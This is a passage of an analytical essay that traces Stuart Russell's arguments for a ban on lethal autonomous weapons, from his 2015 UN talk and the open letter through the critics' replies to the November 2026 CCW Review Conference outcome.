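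Russell has since conceded much of this. In 2016 he thought verification and the diversion of civilian technology might be harder problems than settling the details of a treaty. Russell (2022) warned in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that open-source AI and light onboard computers could turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon. Inspectors might learn more from counting drones and pilots than from examining code, since a state with 100,000 armed drones and a few hundred pilots would raise suspicion that the drones could operate autonomously. This method would not detect a small arsenal.

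Russell's argument about research was stronger. He told the meeting that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI, and in 2019 he pointed out that biology and chemistry flourish although biological and chemical weapons are illegal. A treaty might even make researchers more willing to do other defence work, because they would no longer fear that their results would end up in autonomous weapons. He also thought the field would put its reputation at risk if it kept silent. The comparison with chemistry is less reassuring for manufacturers, because Russell expects a treaty to need industry's cooperation, which drone makers and software companies might find a burden even if university laboratories did not.

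### Accountability

Russell agreed with his opponents on accountability. Human Rights Watch had just published *Mind the Gap*, which argued that it would be difficult to hold anyone responsible for unlawful killings by these weapons. Norway and Belarus shared the concern. Israel said that the people who develop and use a weapon are responsible for ensuring that it operates lawfully. Russell told the Dutch parliament in 2019 that he saw no particular difficulty. He argued that an operator who could have predicted an illegal attack is culpable, and that if the attack was unpredictable, the operator was negligent to launch the weapon.

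But a commander may not be negligent when a weapon does something nobody foresaw, if it had passed its review and was used in the conditions the reviewers approved. Courts also have to know who the operator was. In the same remarks Russell called the weapons "unattributable", and if a swarm can't be traced, there is no one to prosecute.

### Rivals who cheat

Governments that give up a weapon also worry that their rivals will keep it. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell answered with the example of chemical weapons. They are not hard to make, and Syria had made and used them, but the treaty banning them keeps large quantities off the market, and other countries respond harshly to violations. He expected small groups to find it easier over time to build a few autonomous weapons, but a treaty could still prevent the mass production that makes the weapons so dangerous. He also wanted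 states to keep developing defences against swarms.

The answer fits his theory, since a few home-made drones are not a weapon of mass destruction. It is less reassuring about a determined state. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. A country with a large fleet of remotely piloted drones would not need secret factories, because it could keep the autonomous software in reserve and install it when war came.

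### Reactions in the room

The questions after Monday's talks barely addressed the end point of the arms race. Canada came closest when it asked how LAWS could fit into deterrence strategies. The UK asked what to do when every choice is bad and making no decision is the worst. Cuba asked about the effects on civilians and the environment, including the sea. Sierra Leone asked about keeping a human in the loop, and China asked about cyberattacks. The panel had three speakers, and ICRAC's question about the AI community is the only one Wareham records as meant for Russell.

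His themes came up again later in the week. On Tuesday the UK asked whether the weapons might encourage arms races, and proposed more openness about their development. On Thursday China asked another speaker about swarms that could attack a country or a city "like insects". The same day, Iraq said that Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how to keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. The record doesn't show any of them crediting Russell. China had mentioned his warnings about superintelligent AI, but that was before he spoke.

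In his memoir, Russell recalls that the talk delighted the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors and left the American and British delegations disgruntled. He suspects the Americans and British wanted to stay militarily ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons. Cuba and Pakistan already supported a ban. Venezuela's reaction is harder to explain, because the country is missing from both the speakers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) and Boulanin's list of states that backed a ban by March 2016. Its ambassador may have congratulated Russell privately, or Russell may be thinking of his second UN talk, in 2017.

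The appeal to the great powers' self-interest had mainly pleased other countries. On Friday the UK was still "not convinced" that new guidelines or legislation would be of value, and the United States still thought it premature to say where the talks might lead.

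## The July 2015 open letter and the fate of the proposed treaty

When ICRAC asked in Geneva where AI researchers stood, Russell apparently answered that the field was still forming a position. Six weeks later, in late May 2015, *Nature* published four short essays on the ethics of AI. In his, Russell argued that AI researchers' professional societies had an obligation to take a position, as physicists had on nuclear weapons, chemists on chemical agents and biologists on the use of disease in war. He wanted debates at scientific meetings, followed by votes of the members. He wrote that doing nothing was "a vote in favour of continued development and deployment".

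On 6 June, Tegmark (2015) drew attention to the essay in *AI Ethics in Nature*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had co-founded the non-profit the year before to work on large-scale risks from new technology. Seven weeks later, Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Researchers could sign it as individuals, without waiting for their societies to vote.

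### From the briefing to the letter

The letter's opening comes almost word for word from the *Nature* comment. Both texts define autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", exclude cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and predict that deployment will be feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades". According to Wareham, Russell had urged quick action in Geneva, and the later texts gave a rough timeline.

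The letter also takes up Russell's question about the end point of the arms race, which he had come closer to answering since April. According to Gubrud, he asked the delegates that month what the end point was. In May he wrote of its "probable endpoint", and in July the letter called the endpoint "obvious". In *Nature* he foresaw millions of small machines against which people would be "utterly defenceless". The letter instead warns about who will own the weapons, predicting that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce and certain to reach the black market. It does not include the point Russell later made about scalability, that a few people could launch a million weapons. It also omits the one-gram explosive charge and the argument that physics would limit the weapons more than AI would, both of which he had used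 in Geneva and in *Nature*.

The *Nature* article used chemists and biologists as an example of professional duty, whereas the letter says they have "no interest" in building chemical or biological weapons. It says most AI researchers feel the same about AI weapons and fear that other people's work on them will cause a public backlash against the field. The appeal is partly to self-interest, as it was with the diplomats. The letter cites no survey to support its claim about most AI researchers, and the signatures don't show what most of them think, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

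The letter differed from the *Nature* comment most in its demand. The comment had asked researchers to choose a side without setting out a treaty. The letter calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than its own definition of the weapons. The word "offensive" exempts defensive systems such as missile interceptors, but it describes how an army uses a weapon more than how the weapon works, and a drone that can defend a border can usually attack across it too. "Meaningful human control" was the most disputed phrase of the Geneva week, and a government could read it loosely enough to endorse the letter and keep its weapons.

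Both qualifications probably made the letter easier to sign. They also left the hard part to the diplomats.

### Authors and signatories

The letter has no named author. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote only that the institute had "helped organize" it. Russell wrote the sentences it shares with *Nature*, so he must have supplied much of the opening, whoever assembled the rest. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh jointly answered its critics. They were clearly its leading advocates and may well have drafted it together.

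The letter is dated 28 July, but the electronics magazine Elektor covered it the day before in *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015), reporting more than 1,000 signatories from AI and robotics research and nearly 1,000 from other fields. On 29 July, Tegmark gave totals of more than 1,700 researchers and more than 11,000 others. The following week, an invited essay in Scientific American, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), mentioned "some 1,500" researchers, presumably from an earlier count. An undated copy of the letter gives 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. In his memoir, Russell (2022) put the totals at 4,667 and nearly 27,000.

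Newspapers concentrated on Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who did not work in AI research. The specialists who signed are better evidence of opinion in the field. They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the organisation behind the Buenos Aires conference. Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories. They signed as individuals, so this was not the set of votes by professional societies that Russell had asked for in May, but it gave him a better answer to ICRAC's question than he had in April.

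### The first critics

Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, replied within days in IEEE Spectrum with *We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why* (2015). He thought no ban could stop people from building armed robots, because anyone could already buy a quadcopter in a toy shop and commercial demand would keep improving the technology. Engineers should therefore try to make the weapons ethical, he argued. He also accused the letter's supporters of assuming that armed robots would cause more unintended deaths than armed humans.

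The last charge is mistaken, because the letter doesn't assume this and its argument would hold even for robots that never hit the wrong person. The point about toy shops is much stronger. The letter explains the urgency by stressing that the weapons need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials. This also makes a ban harder to enforce, because inspectors would have no telltale material to look for, as they do with uranium in nuclear programmes.

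Sam Wallace made a related objection on the website KurzweilAI that August. He thought the ban was as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons would have been at the height of the Cold War. He argued that governments would work on the weapons in secret for fear that others were doing so, and that terrorists would ignore the treaty.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). They asked how it could be easier to ensure that an enemy's autonomous weapons were ethical than to ensure that nobody produced them. They also accused the supporters of ethical robots of the inconsistency that Russell pointed out again the following January. Their reply is a fairly good argument against Ackerman's alternative, since an enemy willing to break a ban is unlikely to make its weapons ethical, but it doesn't show that a ban would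 work. Russell has to rely there on his claim that a treaty need only prevent mass production, which means that the countries able to mass-produce the weapons have to join.

### *Slaughterbots* and a smaller ban

Those countries were in no hurry, and the Group of Governmental Experts did not meet until November 2017. Russell returned to Geneva that week with *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had made with the Future of Life Institute. It begins with an executive showing an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into a dummy's head. Swarms of the drones then kill politicians and student activists, and nobody can find out who sent them. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that there is still time to stop it.

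The film restored what the letter had left out, including the tiny explosive charge and the attack that needs almost no people to carry it out. It also gave critics a specific scenario to dispute. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Paul Scharre, who had shared the 2015 panel with Russell, objected that the plot assumed that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction and then fail to keep them from terrorists, that the terrorists could coordinate a huge attack, and that the victims would have no effective defence. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues published a rebuttal a few weeks later.

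The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Factories there and in Russia make small armed drones by the million, so mass production now looks realistic, though people pilot most of the drones. Soldiers have had some success catching drones with nets hung over roads, but civilian places such as universities don't have this protection.

Russell's and Scharre's views were closer than the exchange suggests. In 2019 they co-wrote *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* with five other researchers, including Walsh and Ronald Arkin, who had long opposed the ban. The paper proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions.

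Russell later considered an even smaller step, a ban covering only antipersonnel weapons below a certain size. It has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams but kept their artillery. Because a size limit would leave armies their larger weapons, a major power might have seen it as a minor concession in 2015. It looks like a larger one now that small drones are among the most useful weapons in Ukraine.

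### The expert group

The Group of Governmental Experts worked under the CCW's consensus rule and moved slowly. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2021 the group failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021). The group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

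In 2023 members gave the group a more ambitious mandate, asking it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" within three years. Its Dutch chair wrote and repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, Stop Killer Robots' research project. The UN General Assembly had meanwhile called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

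The group's definition ended up close to Russell's, but reaching agreement took eleven years and was not "straight-forward". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. The final version excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the time. Unlike the old British definition, it does not require proof that the machine understands its commander's intentions.

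It was harder to agree on what to forbid. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks to a preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarised the report in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*. The report recommends that states keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

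The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. It wanted two prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second had broad support but did not reach the final text. The prohibition on weapons that target people is closest to what Russell wanted. In the report, the group did ask states to limit the scale of operations, but the purpose was compliance with humanitarian law. A state could respect such limits in every operation and still stockpile a million drones.

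### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Britain, which had opposed a new treaty in 2015, was not among the five.

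The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and its 128 member states had several plans before them.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
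| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The American working paper argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. The American delegation had made a similar argument about precision in 2015. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Russia had not published its position before the meeting. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

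On the other side, the Non-Aligned Movement urged members to pursue a binding instrument quickly. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's mid-week count of supporters. In April 2015, only a handful of states had called for a ban. The shift is large, although the two figures measure different things, because a binding instrument might regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only some.

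The majority then bargained away its own proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed sessions. Delegates first considered negotiating a protocol, then a "framework protocol" that nobody could explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft on the screen still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. that phrase was gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and he relies on talk in the corridors for his claim that Russia's delegates had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate", as The New Indian Express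 reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Reuters also saw Russia repeatedly raise objections and propose small amendments on Friday.

The experts must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. 日本時事新聞, working from the adopted final document, reports that they will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation needs consensus too, so the United States or Russia can block it.

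Mandates to "elaborate" a text have led to treaties before, although Løvold treats the change of verb as a defeat. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. That committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The weapons experts have a stronger mandate than in 2021, when they were to elaborate only "possible measures", or in 2023, when they were to prepare elements, but they still do not know whether their text will be legally binding.

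The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026). Tegmark, who had helped launch the letter eleven years earlier, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

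Løvold and other campaigners want willing states to write a treaty outside the CCW, where no single government could veto it, as some states did for landmines and cluster munitions. However, the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that join. Even the blinding-laser protocol, the campaigners' favourite precedent, had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the CCW. A treaty without the major powers might be worth having for campaigners who mainly want to stigmatise the weapons. It would do less for Russell, whose argument depends on stopping those powers from mass-producing autonomous weapons.
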